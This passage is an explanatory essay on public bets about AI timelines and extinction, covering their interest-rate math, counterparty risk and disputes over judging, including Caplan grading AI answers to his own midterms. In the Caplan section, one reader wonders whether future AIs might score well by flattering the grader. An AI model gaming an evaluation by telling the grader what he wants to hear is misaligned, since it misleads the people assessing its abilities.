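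Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster with short timelines, made a prepaid bet about AGI instead of extinction. His opponent paid him $1,000, and he will pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. Anyone alive can tell whether humans still exist, but AGI needs a judge, so the two named Ramana Kumar as arbiter. They suggested asking whether he agrees on "6/7/2030" that there is convincing evidence of an operational AGI. (They didn't say whether that means June or July.)

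Their guidelines for Kumar include matching or beating any human in virtually all relevant domains, solving hard mathematical problems unlike any in the training data, and performing well even when an opponent tries to make the system fail. The list is openly subject to change by Kumar, so both sides depend heavily on his judgment.

The terms give the payment date only as "today". A reader who replied gave AGI by 2030 about even odds and put its arrival about eight years away, which suggests the payment was made in 2022. If so, the rate is about 1.2% a year. A 2024 start would raise it only to 1.6%.

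| Bet | Paid at the start | Repayment, before inflation | Length | Real annual rate | Chance of repayment needed to match 2% a year | To match 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 65% | 94% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% | 54% | 60% |
| Caplan–Colbourn | $250 | $500 | 3.7 to 4 years | 19–21% | 54% | about 60% |
| Kokotajlo | $1,000 | $1,100 | about 8 years | about 1.2% | over 100% | over 100% |

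The last two columns show how likely repayment must be for the prepaying side to match, on average, an investment that earns 2% or 5% above inflation. Repayment can fail because the event happens or because the pessimist doesn't pay.

Grilo did this calculation before he signed. He assumed a long-run real return of 5% on shares, so he needed to expect 60% of the money back to do as well as shares, and he expected 90%. Caplan's first bet leaves much less room for error if he would otherwise have bought shares. Kokotajlo's opponent would earn less than a 2% investment would return, even if repayment were certain, so profit was probably not the motive.

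### Why not borrow from a bank?

If a prepaid bet is a loan, the pessimist can look for one with lower interest. Kokotajlo made this argument in 2020 in *How can I bet on short timelines*. He wrote that money was valuable to him only before the "point of no return", his term for the moment after which people can no longer do much about how AI turns out. Even if someone paid him up front, he would do better with a low-interest loan. His later bet was more or less a loan of that kind, with interest of roughly 1.2%.

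Suppose the pessimist thinks the world will end with probability p before repayment is due. If a prepaid bet gives them €10,000 now in return for €20,000 later, its expected cost is (1 − p) × €20,000. Borrowing the same €10,000 from a bank at interest rate b for T years has an expected cost of (1 − p) × €10,000 × (1 + b)^T, since they wouldn't repay the bank either if the world ended. Both costs include the factor 1 − p, so the pessimist should choose the smaller repayment whether p is 1% or 99%.

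The probability does affect whether to borrow at all, but a pessimist who accepts a bet at 21% mainly shows that they have no cheaper credit or want something besides the money. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the Grilo–Colbourn terms were a bad bet for Colbourn, who could instead borrow 10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about 15,000 four years later.

Colbourn replied that no bank would lend to him. He owned property and other investments, but his income was small and irregular, and he had already failed to get a mortgage. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, though the rate might rise above 15%. If he borrowed €10,000 for the length of his bet, he would owe about €14,200 at 10% or €16,700 at 15%. With inflation at 3%, the bet would cost him about €22,300.

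Credit limits therefore explain only part of his choice. A crypto lender demands collateral and can sell it if prices fall, but Grilo can't do this. Borrowers usually repay ordinary bank loans in monthly instalments, so someone who expects the world to end in three years would hand back much of the money before then. With a prepaid bet, they would repay nothing until the bet ended.

Colbourn bet mainly for publicity. He wanted to show how seriously he took the danger, and a personal loan wouldn't have attracted attention. One reader objected to bets that look like judgments about the facts but that the bettor expects to lose money on, in the hope that the publicity for a cause will make up for the loss. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose. He thought there was about a 50% chance he would never have to repay, and he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived.

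Because of the second reason, the bet is weaker evidence that Colbourn feared extinction than he hoped. An investor who expects to more than double his money in under four years would be glad to borrow at 21% whatever he thought about AI. Still, Colbourn's willingness to go up to $250,000 suggests that the bet was more than a gesture.

He also wanted PauseAI to get the money early. He thought a dollar given to the group in 2024 was worth far more than two in 2028, because it might help prevent the disaster. That is a good reason to borrow, but it applies to money from any lender. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Colbourn could also donate €10,000 of his own, and that if he couldn't afford to, Grilo should worry about being repaid. A plausible answer is that Colbourn seems to have been rich in assets he didn't want to sell, but repayment would then depend on things like start-up shares and cryptocurrency.

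Caplan draws a harsher conclusion from the loan argument. He says people who took their own pessimism seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their last years, but he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be doing so. This has some force against anyone who claims near certainty, but less against someone who puts the risk at 50%, since they would expect an even chance of having to repay the debts. Somebody trying to prevent the disaster also has more use for a good reputation than for the pleasures they could buy with borrowed money.

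Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply similar reasoning to whole markets. If investors expected AI either to kill them or to make them much richer, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates would rise. Yet rates on loans of 30 to 50 years are low. Chow and colleagues conclude that either advanced AI is further off than many forecasters think or markets are badly wrong about it. A critic replied that rates may not rise before the technology arrives. In that case, an investor who is right about AI would never enjoy the profit, which is the same problem the pessimist faces in a bet.

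In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), which he posted as kokotajlod, Kokotajlo suggested paying cash and getting something other than money in return, since cheaper money wasn't really his aim. He might pay a sceptic now in return for a public admission and a platform later, if the sceptic came to agree with him. He might buy two recorded two-hour conversations. Or each side might spend a share of its working hours on the other's projects, the sceptic for five years and then Kokotajlo for the rest of his life.

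Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with longer timelines, said he would accept Kokotajlo's first idea, though he would like to think he'd give the credit anyway. Kokotajlo had already noticed the weakness in that idea, which is that the sceptic decides whether Kokotajlo was right and has a reason to decide that he wasn't. Shah valued the conversations at no more than $4,000 and doubted that either man would change his mind much. He refused to trade working hours because he thought he would achieve perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much on projects he didn't believe in.

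### The optimist's risk

In a prepaid bet the optimist pays up front, so only the optimist bears the risk that the other side won't pay. One reader of Caplan's 2017 post thought the main uncertainty was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

Escrow is the usual way to guarantee repayment, but it defeats the purpose of a bet paid in advance, because the pessimist can't spend whatever he locks up to protect the optimist. If Colbourn had put €20,000 in escrow to guarantee his debt to Grilo, with €10,000 going to PauseAI, he would have had less to spend before the end of the world than if he had donated €10,000 himself.

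Collateral can work if it is something the pessimist would have kept anyway. Colbourn thought humanity had about an even chance of surviving the next five years, so he planned to keep roughly half of his wealth for the long term. He also owned a house that he rented out, and another reader was willing to bet up to $10,000 with such a property as collateral. But Colbourn had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court wouldn't enforce the contract. He also considered automated cryptocurrency contracts, but these would have required collateral worth far more than the debt in case prices fell.

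That left Colbourn's reputation, which he said he valued more than the money at stake, though he didn't expect strangers to take his word for it. Grilo relied on what he knew of Colbourn and on information Colbourn shared with him, and was also reassured by Colbourn's altruistic motive. Both men signed informally with their full names, and the terms bind Colbourn's heirs. If Grilo dies first, the money goes to the charity he named most recently, which at the time was The Humane League, an animal-welfare group.

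The altruistic motive could also be a reason not to repay. A reader named Sasha argued that if the world is almost certainly doomed, and spending the repayment money might help save it, a committed pessimist should spend it and worry about their reputation in the unlikely event of survival. Colbourn rejected this, saying that sacrificing common goods for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger. Grilo answered more practically that the world would probably look much the same in 2027, so Colbourn would be no more desperate then than in 2024.

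Grilo's reply is persuasive if he is right about AI. But if he is wrong and the danger grows visibly, Colbourn will be under the most pressure to default when repayment is due. A commenter made a similar point about Yudkowsky in 2017, saying that his creditworthiness was tied to his devotion to the cause and that Caplan would reassess it as the risks became clearer.

These bets also depend on the parties being friends, or at least belonging to the same circle. Kokotajlo and his opponent agreed to renegotiate in good faith if anything unforeseen happened, which only helps if each side expects good faith from the other. Colbourn had wanted to bet against an opponent of AI safety, because he thought that would make a stronger public statement, but the offers came mostly from people who shared many of his concerns. Another sceptic of near-term AGI refused to bet this way, saying that a seven-year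 loan to a stranger in another country would amount to a gift.

Neither of Colbourn's debts is due yet. Grilo's comes first, in January 2028.

### Repeated two-year contracts

If the parties want neither escrow nor a long loan to a stranger, they could settle more often. Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, described a way to bet on a distant event without waiting for it. After an agreed period, five years in his example, both parties privately tell a trusted intermediary how likely they now think the event is. The intermediary announces both figures at the same time. Either party can then end the bet, and the payout depends on how far the average of the two figures has moved from the original odds.

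Suppose Ana bets that AGI will arrive by 2040 and Ben bets that it won't, at an implied probability of 30%. The stakes total $1,000, so Ana puts up $300 and Ben $700. At the first review, Ana reports a probability of 60% and Ben reports 30%, for an average of 45%. That is 15 points above the original 30%, so under the simplest version of the rule, Ben pays Ana 15% of the $1,000, or $150.

Ben could reduce what he owes by lying. If he reported 10%, the average would be 35% and he would owe only $50. To discourage this, Besiroglu would make each party accept follow-up bets at the odds they report, on either side. Ana could then back AGI at 10% against Ben, who privately thinks the chance is 30%. On a new bet with total stakes of $500, he would expect to lose $100, the same amount the lie saved him. Honesty would therefore leave Ben better off only if the follow-up bet were more than half the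 size of the original. Besiroglu asks only for a "non-trivial fraction", which may be too little.

In 2022 Besiroglu and fellow researcher Matthew Barnett included the method in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, with two-year contracts repeated until the final deadline. Someone who expects money to lose its value after AGI can then receive winnings while they are still useful. The short contracts also reduce counterparty risk, because neither side has to trust the other for a decade at a time.

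One commenter, Dagon, doubted that the two figures would move towards the truth. People who bet against each other often think their opponent is irrational, and two years of ambiguous news may not change that. Dagon preferred to find shorter-term events for which the parties' theories lead to different predictions.

Michael St Jules pointed out that Ana could collect her $150 even if neither she nor Ben had learned anything since making the bet. If she had put the probability at 60% and Ben at 30% from the beginning, she would still be paid, because the original odds were much better for her than for him. Besiroglu answered that the side with the more favorable odds expects to gain in any bet. That is true, but an event decides the payment in an ordinary bet. Here Ana can win merely by having bargained well, so readers couldn't treat the payment as evidence that she had been right.

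The follow-up bets may also work less well for the people who most need early payment. If Ana thinks money will be nearly worthless after AGI, a follow-up bet is worth taking only if Ben's reported figure rises before then. Ben may know this and conclude that he can safely misstate the figure slightly.

### Grilo's open challenge

Another way to compensate a bettor whose winnings would lose value is to make winning more likely. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, Grilo summarised a new analysis of surveys of AI researchers. The median expert gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Grilo then offered to bet $10,000 at even odds with anyone who had much shorter timelines. If a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI resolves unambiguously by the end of 2028, he pays. If not, the other side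 pays him in January 2029. Both sums rise with inflation from January 2025, and neither side pays in advance.

Superintelligence in that question means an AI that can do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. Grilo acknowledged that even someone who gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2028 would lose out if Grilo was less likely to pay after superintelligence arrived, or if the money would do less good by then. He was willing to agree on a later deadline in such cases, which would raise the other side's chance of winning.

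In his example, the bettor chooses a date by which they think superintelligence is 60% likely, and they think Grilo is 80% likely to pay if it comes. The expected gain is then 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1, or 8% of the stake. In general, if a dollar won is worth v times as much as a dollar lost, an even-money bet is attractive when

p > 1 / (1 + v)

The bettor needs to be about 56% sure of winning at v = 0.8, 91% at v = 0.1, and 99% at v = 0.01. A later deadline can easily make up for a modest loss of value. For larger losses, the bettor has to choose a date by which they are almost certain AGI will have arrived, which may be decades away even if they think it will probably come soon. If v is zero, no deadline is late enough to make the bet worthwhile.

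One reader thought that v might be orders of magnitude lower and that no bet of this kind could be rational for both sides. The reader argued that by the time Metaculus recognised superintelligence, people would have made most of the important decisions about AI safety, so $10,000 could do little to influence them. The reader compared it to winning a bet on nuclear war just as the government tells everyone to seek shelter. Grilo preferred to compare it to the Cuban missile crisis, when people could still reduce the expected damage. He also argued that big donors should move money between years until a dollar does the same amount of good in every year.

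Grilo's argument describes how donors should behave, but a bettor has to judge how useful money will actually be. A reader named Oscar thought that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, didn't have enough staff to make all the worthwhile grants at the time. If so, a dollar in 2025 would do more good than one in 2029. Grilo suspected that people turned him down because they didn't really believe in short timelines, but they could also have had several other reasons, based on his own list of conditions.

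Vojta, a reader who thought superintelligence would probably be bad news, proposed returning to a prepaid bet. Grilo would pay $10,000 immediately and get it back with a premium in January 2029 if the question hadn't resolved or Vojta was still alive. Vojta wouldn't pay a 100% premium but would start to consider 50%. Over four years, that is about 11% a year, roughly half the rate Colbourn agreed to pay.

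Other readers disliked the bet's dependence on Metaculus. The site could close or reword the question, or recognise superintelligence only years after it appeared, in which case Grilo would win despite being wrong. The question also measures the time between a weaker form of AGI and superintelligence, so a dispute over the weaker definition could spoil it. Grilo said neither side would pay if the result was ambiguous, and offered to cancel the bet if the criteria changed. Yanni, another reader, asked why anyone worried about AI would put $10,000 into a bet on a niche forum instead of donating it. Grilo answered that the winner's donations would replace the loser's, which each side should expect to be an improvement. He had also written to prominent people who worry about AI, without success.

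When Grilo repeated his offer elsewhere, a reader named Ryan proposed different terms. Grilo would pay $50,000 immediately and receive about $75,000 if AI couldn't automate the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. Ryan calculated that figure by adding 4.5% a year in interest, then increasing the total by a fifth as the actual wager, which implies a probability of about 17% that AI would reach the milestone. He chose software engineering because he wanted a milestone that would come while people could still intervene. Grilo declined because the sum was a large part of his savings and he expected shares to earn more than 4.5%. He also agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by then, and doubted only that this would cause explosive economic growth.

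In May 2025 Grilo did find an opponent for a smaller bet on a possible consequence of AI. David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong record, bet $1,000 against Grilo's $2,000 that US unemployment would rise above 8%. Manheim's reasons included the chance of an ordinary recession, so the result may be weak evidence about AI timelines. But Manheim did not need to be paid in advance, because he expected money to be worth more to him if he won.

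## Matthew Barnett's two bets on benchmarks and exams

Barnett and Besiroglu's main offer, published in April 2022, was a bet against seven AI milestones. The repeated two-year contracts were an optional extra. Both men had conceded the main bet by the end of 2023, two years before its first deadline. By then Barnett had also bet Bryan Caplan that AI would progress quickly.

### The claim and the seven milestones

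Barnett and Besiroglu were answering a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and the dangers of AI. Its author put the chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism, a charitable movement that takes AI risk seriously, to sound the alarm. The two men thought this was strongly overstated and might push those leaders into something hasty. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* they offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these things would happen by the deadline:

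1. An AI model scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects.
2. A developer trains a single model, other than a self-driving system, with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations or with computing that would cost $1 billion to rent.
3. A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator or the ability to run code.
4. A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one answer per problem that passes every test case.
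5. An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad on questions that were not in its training data.
6. A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads an ordinary dishwasher and stacks a cabinet without breaking anything, in less than 120% of the average human time.
7. Tesla's full self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

(A model could also be an ensemble, meaning several models working together.)

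They offered even odds for 1 January 2026 and 3:1 odds in their own favor for 1 January 2030. Those odds implied a 50% chance that two or more milestones would be met by the first deadline and a 75% chance by the second. Tomás B., a forum user, took the first bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, staking $1,500 against their $500, to show that he took his own beliefs seriously. He suggested naming an arbiter, but the published terms don't include one. If the parties disagreed about whether the robot met the conditions, they would email the paper's or video's first author and ask.

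One reader objected that the bet didn't contradict the post, because someone who gives a disaster a 30% chance has no obvious reason to accept a bet that is only worth taking if a related event has a 50% or 75% chance. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so a person who thought AGI might be that close should consider them much more likely than 30%. He wrote that he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while AI still couldn't drive, wash dishes or solve word problems.

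The post's author, who had already retracted it, replied that an AI could become dangerous by being extremely good at software engineering while its grasp of the physical world stayed much the same. On that view, the robot and Tesla conditions are poor measures of danger. But the author also thought that AI would probably meet the MMLU and APPS conditions in the scenario the post described, and those two would have been enough to win the bet.

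Other readers concluded that Barnett must have short timelines himself, since he was giving AI a fair chance of passing such tests within eight years. Barnett said there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, and reshaping the economy. He put his chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%, but took it because at 3:1 odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. So neither side thought the milestones closely matched the original claim, and the result could change opinion on that claim only a little.

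### Why two out of seven was a low bar

Each milestone looked hard in 2022, but the bettors on fast progress needed only two. If every milestone has the same probability m and they are independent of each other, then

probability of two or more = 1 − (1 − m)^7 − 7m(1 − m)^6

The second term is the chance that no milestone is reached, and the third covers the seven ways in which exactly one is. If each milestone has a 15% chance, the chance of two or more is 28%. At 30% each, it is 67%. The even odds that Barnett and Besiroglu offered correspond to a chance of about 23% for each milestone, and the 2030 odds to about 34%. Someone could think each milestone was unlikely to be reached by 2026 and still have good reason to bet that at least two would be.

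Milestones of unequal difficulty can lower the bar further. Suppose two of them have a 70% chance each and the other five have 5% each. The average is slightly under 24%, but the chance that at least two are met is 59%. Including an extremely difficult robotics milestone doesn't protect a bettor who has misjudged the two easiest ones.

Correlation works the other way, at least at first. A single language model might pass the tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so progress on one makes progress on the others more likely. A reader pointed out when Barnett conceded that several weak milestones don't add up to a certain loss for this reason. Suppose there is a 30% chance of fast progress, in which each milestone has a 60% chance, and a 70% chance of slow progress, in which each has a 7% chance. Each still has an overall chance of about 23%, but the chance of two or more falls from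 50% to 35%, because the successes bunch together in the fast case. If all seven always arrived together, it would fall to 23%. (The effect reverses only when each milestone has a chance below about 6%.)

Correlation therefore made the bet safer for Barnett and Besiroglu than the simple formula suggests. It also meant that if a model reached one milestone, they would have more reason to worry about the rest. In the same example, once a model reaches any given milestone, the chance of fast progress rises from 30% to nearly 80%, and the chance that at least one of the other six follows is 86%, compared with 79% if the milestones were independent.

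In June 2022, within three months of the bets, Google's Minerva model scored just over 50% on the MATH benchmark, where the best earlier result was 6.9%. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. At those probabilities, he could expect only to break even on each bet.

Barnett downloaded the dataset, read the problems himself, and found that many only required plugging numbers into a formula, so he didn't conclude that language models had become surprisingly good at mathematics. Until then, he had relied on other people's descriptions and the hard examples they liked to quote. The 6.9% was also misleading, since it came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, and nobody had fine-tuned anything larger. A commenter replied that this was a reason for shorter timelines, because it meant that existing models had abilities nobody had measured.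 The commenter offered to bet again at the same odds on something harder than MATH, but Barnett declined, saying his mistake the first time had been carelessness.

### Barnett's criticism of his own list

Barnett later went through the list again and found fault with six of the seven milestones:

| Milestone | What he thought was wrong |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Guessing scores 25%, 80% wouldn't show much competence, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
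| Training run | Computing per run was doubling every six months, which would pass the threshold in time |
| MATH | About 80% of the problems needed no real mathematical insight |
| APPS | Programs could pass every test case without being correct, as Google DeepMind's work on its AlphaCode system had shown |
| Olympiad gold | Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose criteria the bet borrowed, may have exaggerated the difficulty |
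| Tesla | Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so the bar was lower than he had imagined |
| Robot | Nothing: he still suspected that he and Besiroglu were right |

These are different sorts of mistake. The APPS test was defective because a model could pass it without having the skill it was supposed to measure. The training-run milestone was a sound measure, but Barnett hadn't extended a known trend to the deadline. MMLU is somewhere in between. One reader disagreed with him about it, arguing that 80% was a respectable result because ordinary people score about 35% and experts about 90%. That seems right, but a score that is hard for most people to reach can still be easy to predict from a graph.

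Barnett was shocked that he had reasoned so poorly about almost every item, and called the bet a bad one even for someone with medium or long timelines. He was also surprised that so few people had taken it. One reader suspected that people with short timelines didn't believe in them as firmly as they claimed. Barnett's more charitable explanation was that hardly anyone had looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak they were. The comments from 2022 support his explanation. A reader who worked with robots predicted that AI would fail the MMLU, MATH, APPS and olympiad milestones even by 2030, though he didn't want to bet money on it. Some people who did believe in short timelines stayed out because money might be worth little to them if they won.

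### Two concessions and a missing acceptance

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, in the week that OpenAI released GPT-4, although he didn't think he had lost yet. Some readers counted the MMLU milestone as met because GPT-4 averaged 86.4%, but the terms required more than 80% on each of the 57 tasks, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had achieved that. Another reader thought that a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might meet the training-run milestone. Barnett explained that the terms referred to the cost of a single training run, and that a supercomputer could be used for many.

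He seems to have been right on both points, but he could expect such arguments until 2030. He wrote that he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. He also thought that any win of his would probably be on a technicality and not very interesting.

Conceding cost little money. A bettor who wins keeps their own stake and collects the other side's, so by conceding they give up an expected value equal to the combined stakes multiplied by their remaining chance of winning. The combined stakes were $1,000 in the first bet and $2,000 in the second. If Barnett still had a 5% chance of winning each, he and Besiroglu together would have given up $150 in expected value by conceding both.

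Barnett conceded only for himself and said he wasn't asking Besiroglu to join him. Besiroglu conceded nine months later, on 23 December 2023. One of the winners confirmed that both men had paid and promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research.

That winner had accepted the early settlement on the unusual condition that he could reverse the decision and the payment if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor". He seems to have meant that slow AI progress would be good news for everyone, and that he would gladly return the money in that case. The condition also shifted the counterparty risk to Barnett and Besiroglu. Once they had paid, they could recover the money only if the winner remembered his promise and kept it.

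When Barnett conceded, another commenter said he had taken the bet too. Barnett thought the commenter had only said he was open to it, and that they had never agreed. The commenter explained that he had read the post as an open offer that anyone could accept by replying. He had since seen that Barnett followed up with Tomás B. and Helm-Burger to confirm their bets, so he agreed that he had no bet. He said he cared more about the forecast than the $1,000.

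The original post left room for this confusion because it set a limit of $1,000 without saying how many people could bet or how they should accept. Levy's handshake in 1968 was less formal, but he at least knew who he was betting against. If the commenter had been less relaxed, or the sum larger, the two could have ended up in a real dispute.

It matters when a reply to a bet offer becomes an agreement, because a condition that sounds reasonable can soon become unclear. In a separate reply, a reader said he was willing to take the 2030 bet on the condition that it would be void if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. After GPT-4 came out, somebody asked him whether OpenAI had triggered this condition by spending months testing the model before releasing it. He wasn't sure, even though he had written the condition himself less than a year earlier.

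### Which milestones AI has reached

About three years after the offer, a reader judged that all the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been met, but that the two "real world" ones, presumably the robot and the Tesla, had not. AI systems reached gold-medal scores on the olympiad in July 2025, which is consistent with that assessment.

The others are harder to judge under the written rules. A high average on MMLU doesn't show that a model passed 80% on every task. The terms also exclude results from models that had test questions in their training data, which outsiders can rarely check. In 2024 a commenter cited a paper as significant evidence that models had trained on MATH problems, because they did worse when researchers changed the numbers. Another reader replied that competition problems often use numbers chosen to work out neatly, so changing them would make the problems harder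 for people too.

Barnett noticed a different weakness. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that he would probably lose unless something odd happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the benchmarks in the bet. Each benchmark milestone requires a public document, so a model that could easily pass doesn't count until somebody runs the test and reports the result. Researchers have less reason to do that once a benchmark is too easy.

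The same problem affects the remaining milestones. A robot counts only if a public video or report gives its failure rate and its time for at least ten dishes. Tesla itself would have to publish an error rate for its cars that includes the mistakes drivers prevented. Either milestone could therefore remain unmet because nobody had released the figures. The training run needs a credible cost estimate based on the lowest rental price among three cloud companies, adjusted to 2022 dollars, so it is hard to say whether any developer has met that milestone.

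Tomás B. would probably have won in January 2026 even if nobody had conceded, since he needed only the olympiad and one of the three benchmarks. In February 2025, before the olympiad result, traders on Manifold gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning on the original terms for 2026, and a 2% chance for 2030.

One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against and expect AGI between 2025 and 2029, because slow progress would have refuted the claim and progress had been fast. But fast progress doesn't establish the claim, particularly when, as Barnett thought, AI could pass the bet's tests well before AGI. He said his forecast depended on what people meant by AGI. His median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. His median for one that radically transforms the human condition had moved from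 about 2070 to 2047.

### The bet on Bryan Caplan's exams

Barnett's next bet was also about college exams. In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm he had set his labour economics students a few months earlier. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their students. Caplan expected a C-minus. *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* reports that the chatbot scored 31 out of 100. Caplan thought this showed that enthusiasts were picking out AI's best answers.

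Barnett was surprised that anyone could find a D disappointing. He wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that computers could barely make sense of a sentence ten years earlier. He challenged Caplan to a bet on how AI would do in the coming years. Caplan accepted because he thought at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. A reader replied that anyone who predicts this way will nearly always be right but will miss every technology that changes the world.

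Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, gives the terms:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam once.
- Caplan grades the answers on the scale he uses for his students. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five of the six.
- The stake is $500 each, and Barnett pays his at the start.
- If Barnett thinks that an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist both men accept. That person can exclude the exam and replace it with the midterm before it.
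- If they exclude more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his $500 back.
- If either man dies or becomes incapacitated and can't carry out the terms, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

Caplan gave an A for any score of 60 or more on the labour economics exam, so an A is easier to get than it may sound. Getting five out of six still requires consistency. If an AI has the same independent chance of an A on each exam, that chance must be about 74% for Barnett to have an even chance of winning.

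In this bet, unlike the bets on the end of the world, the believer in fast progress pays first and carries the counterparty risk. The terms don't explicitly require Caplan to return the $500 as well as pay his own stake, but he presumably would, since otherwise Barnett could at best get his own money back. If so, Barnett turns $500 into $1,000 over six years if he wins, and would need a 67% chance of winning to do as well on average as an investment that earns 5% a year. The two men say they adjusted the terms for expected inflation, but they don't show how.

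### GPT-4 retakes the exam

Two months later, a reader named Collin Gray ran the same midterm through GPT-4 for Caplan. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave its answers 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029, and he wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me."

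Caplan wondered whether the training data included his blog post with the questions and model answers. Friends told him it didn't. In April 2023 he tested GPT-4 on an exam from a new course that had no earlier papers. His *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90, the best in the class. This result is stronger because it doesn't depend on what anyone believed about the training data.

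Neither exam settles the bet, whose rules require six midterms. After the first A, Caplan said he wasn't conceding because he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate implies that the AI would get an A on roughly nine exams out of ten. He also pointed out that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. In July 2023, when he announced another bet with Barnett in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan wrote that Barnett seemed likely to win this one. Manifold traders gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning in February 2025. There is no sign that he has conceded or graded the six official exams, so the bet appears to be still open.

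Barnett had conceded in a similar position, in the same month that GPT-4 got its first A, but Caplan did not have to do the same. His criteria leave much less room for strangers to declare victory on his behalf, so he had less to gain by ending the argument. Holding out does leave Barnett with one risk, because he loses his $500 if Caplan dies before the exams take place.

### When one bettor grades the exam

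Caplan writes the questions, sets the grade boundaries and marks the answers, with his own money and reputation at stake. He does not mark blind, as he admitted when he graded ChatGPT, and he conceded that a sceptical reader could call him biased.

The terms give Barnett some protection. Caplan's students take the same exams and are graded on the same scale, so he can't easily make them impossible for an AI without failing his class. The right of appeal to Tabarrok also helps. Tabarrok is Caplan's colleague, but he told Caplan that AI was better than their students, so he has no obvious reason to side with Caplan.

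However, Tabarrok can only remove an exam. He can't change a B to an A, and Caplan also grades the replacement. If Caplan were determined to cheat, Barnett could keep appealing until the fifth exclusion cancelled the bet and he recovered his stake, but he could never force a win. The bet was therefore only worth making if Barnett trusted Caplan to grade honestly.

Barnett had some evidence for trusting Caplan, who had won all 24 of his previous bets by Barnett's count. In Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, an earlier opponent recalls wondering why Caplan hadn't contacted him about the result of their bet. He considered whether Caplan had lost and was keeping quiet, but dismissed the idea immediately because he thought Caplan far too honourable. Caplan had actually won and forgotten the end date. However, that bet was settled by official education statistics that anybody could look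 up, while exam grades leave more room for a biased judge to fool himself as well as others.

Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions about Caplan's bets, notes that he had made more than 20 public bets without losing one. That record gives him a reason to avoid a first loss, but it would be worthless if people thought he had graded unfairly to avoid losing, and $500 is a small sum compared with that damage to his reputation.

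The two As are better evidence of Caplan's honesty than the D. The low mark he gave ChatGPT agreed with what he already believed, but giving GPT-4 a high mark made him more likely to lose money and his winning streak. He also published every question, answer and mark so that readers could check. Barnett, who stood to gain from an A, had graded a separate GPT-4 attempt at the labour economics exam while trying to imitate Caplan's strictness, and gave it only 66, a lower score than Caplan awarded.

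The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4 wrote different answers in the two attempts. On the minimum-wage question, both answers included the claim that low-paid workers would become worse off as inflation eroded the legal minimum, and both contained the same error of confusing a rise in demand for labour with a rise in the amount employers want to buy. Caplan gave 17 out of 20 and Barnett gave 8. One answer was somewhat better on employment, but a nine-point gap suggests that the score depends a good deal on who marks it. Both totals were above 60, so the choice of marker made no difference to the grade.

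Honest grading can also reflect the grader's opinions. On the new exam, Caplan took off points because GPT-4 missed what he called the real point of an experiment with a universal basic income, which was to persuade supporters of the policy that it is misguided. One reader complained that he was marking the AI down for disagreeing with his politics. Another called the scheme capricious, and a third wondered whether future AIs would do well by learning to flatter the grader. An AI that has read enough of Caplan's writing might earn an A partly by predicting what he thinks. His students can do the same, and the bet only requires him to treat the AI like one of them.

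Other people have continued to accept Caplan as the judge of his own bets. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a $5,000 bet with a prominent funder of AI safety work. The result depends on what Caplan himself finds plausible by the end of 2044.

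## Scott Alexander's bet on AI images and the dispute over who had won

Caplan grades the exams in his own bet, but Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, named an outside judge for his June 2022 bet on whether AI could draw five pictures. Over the next three years, four different graders scored attempts at the pictures and disagreed about a bell, some lipstick and the colour of a ball, although the bet had seemed to leave the judge very little to decide.

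### Five pictures and a date

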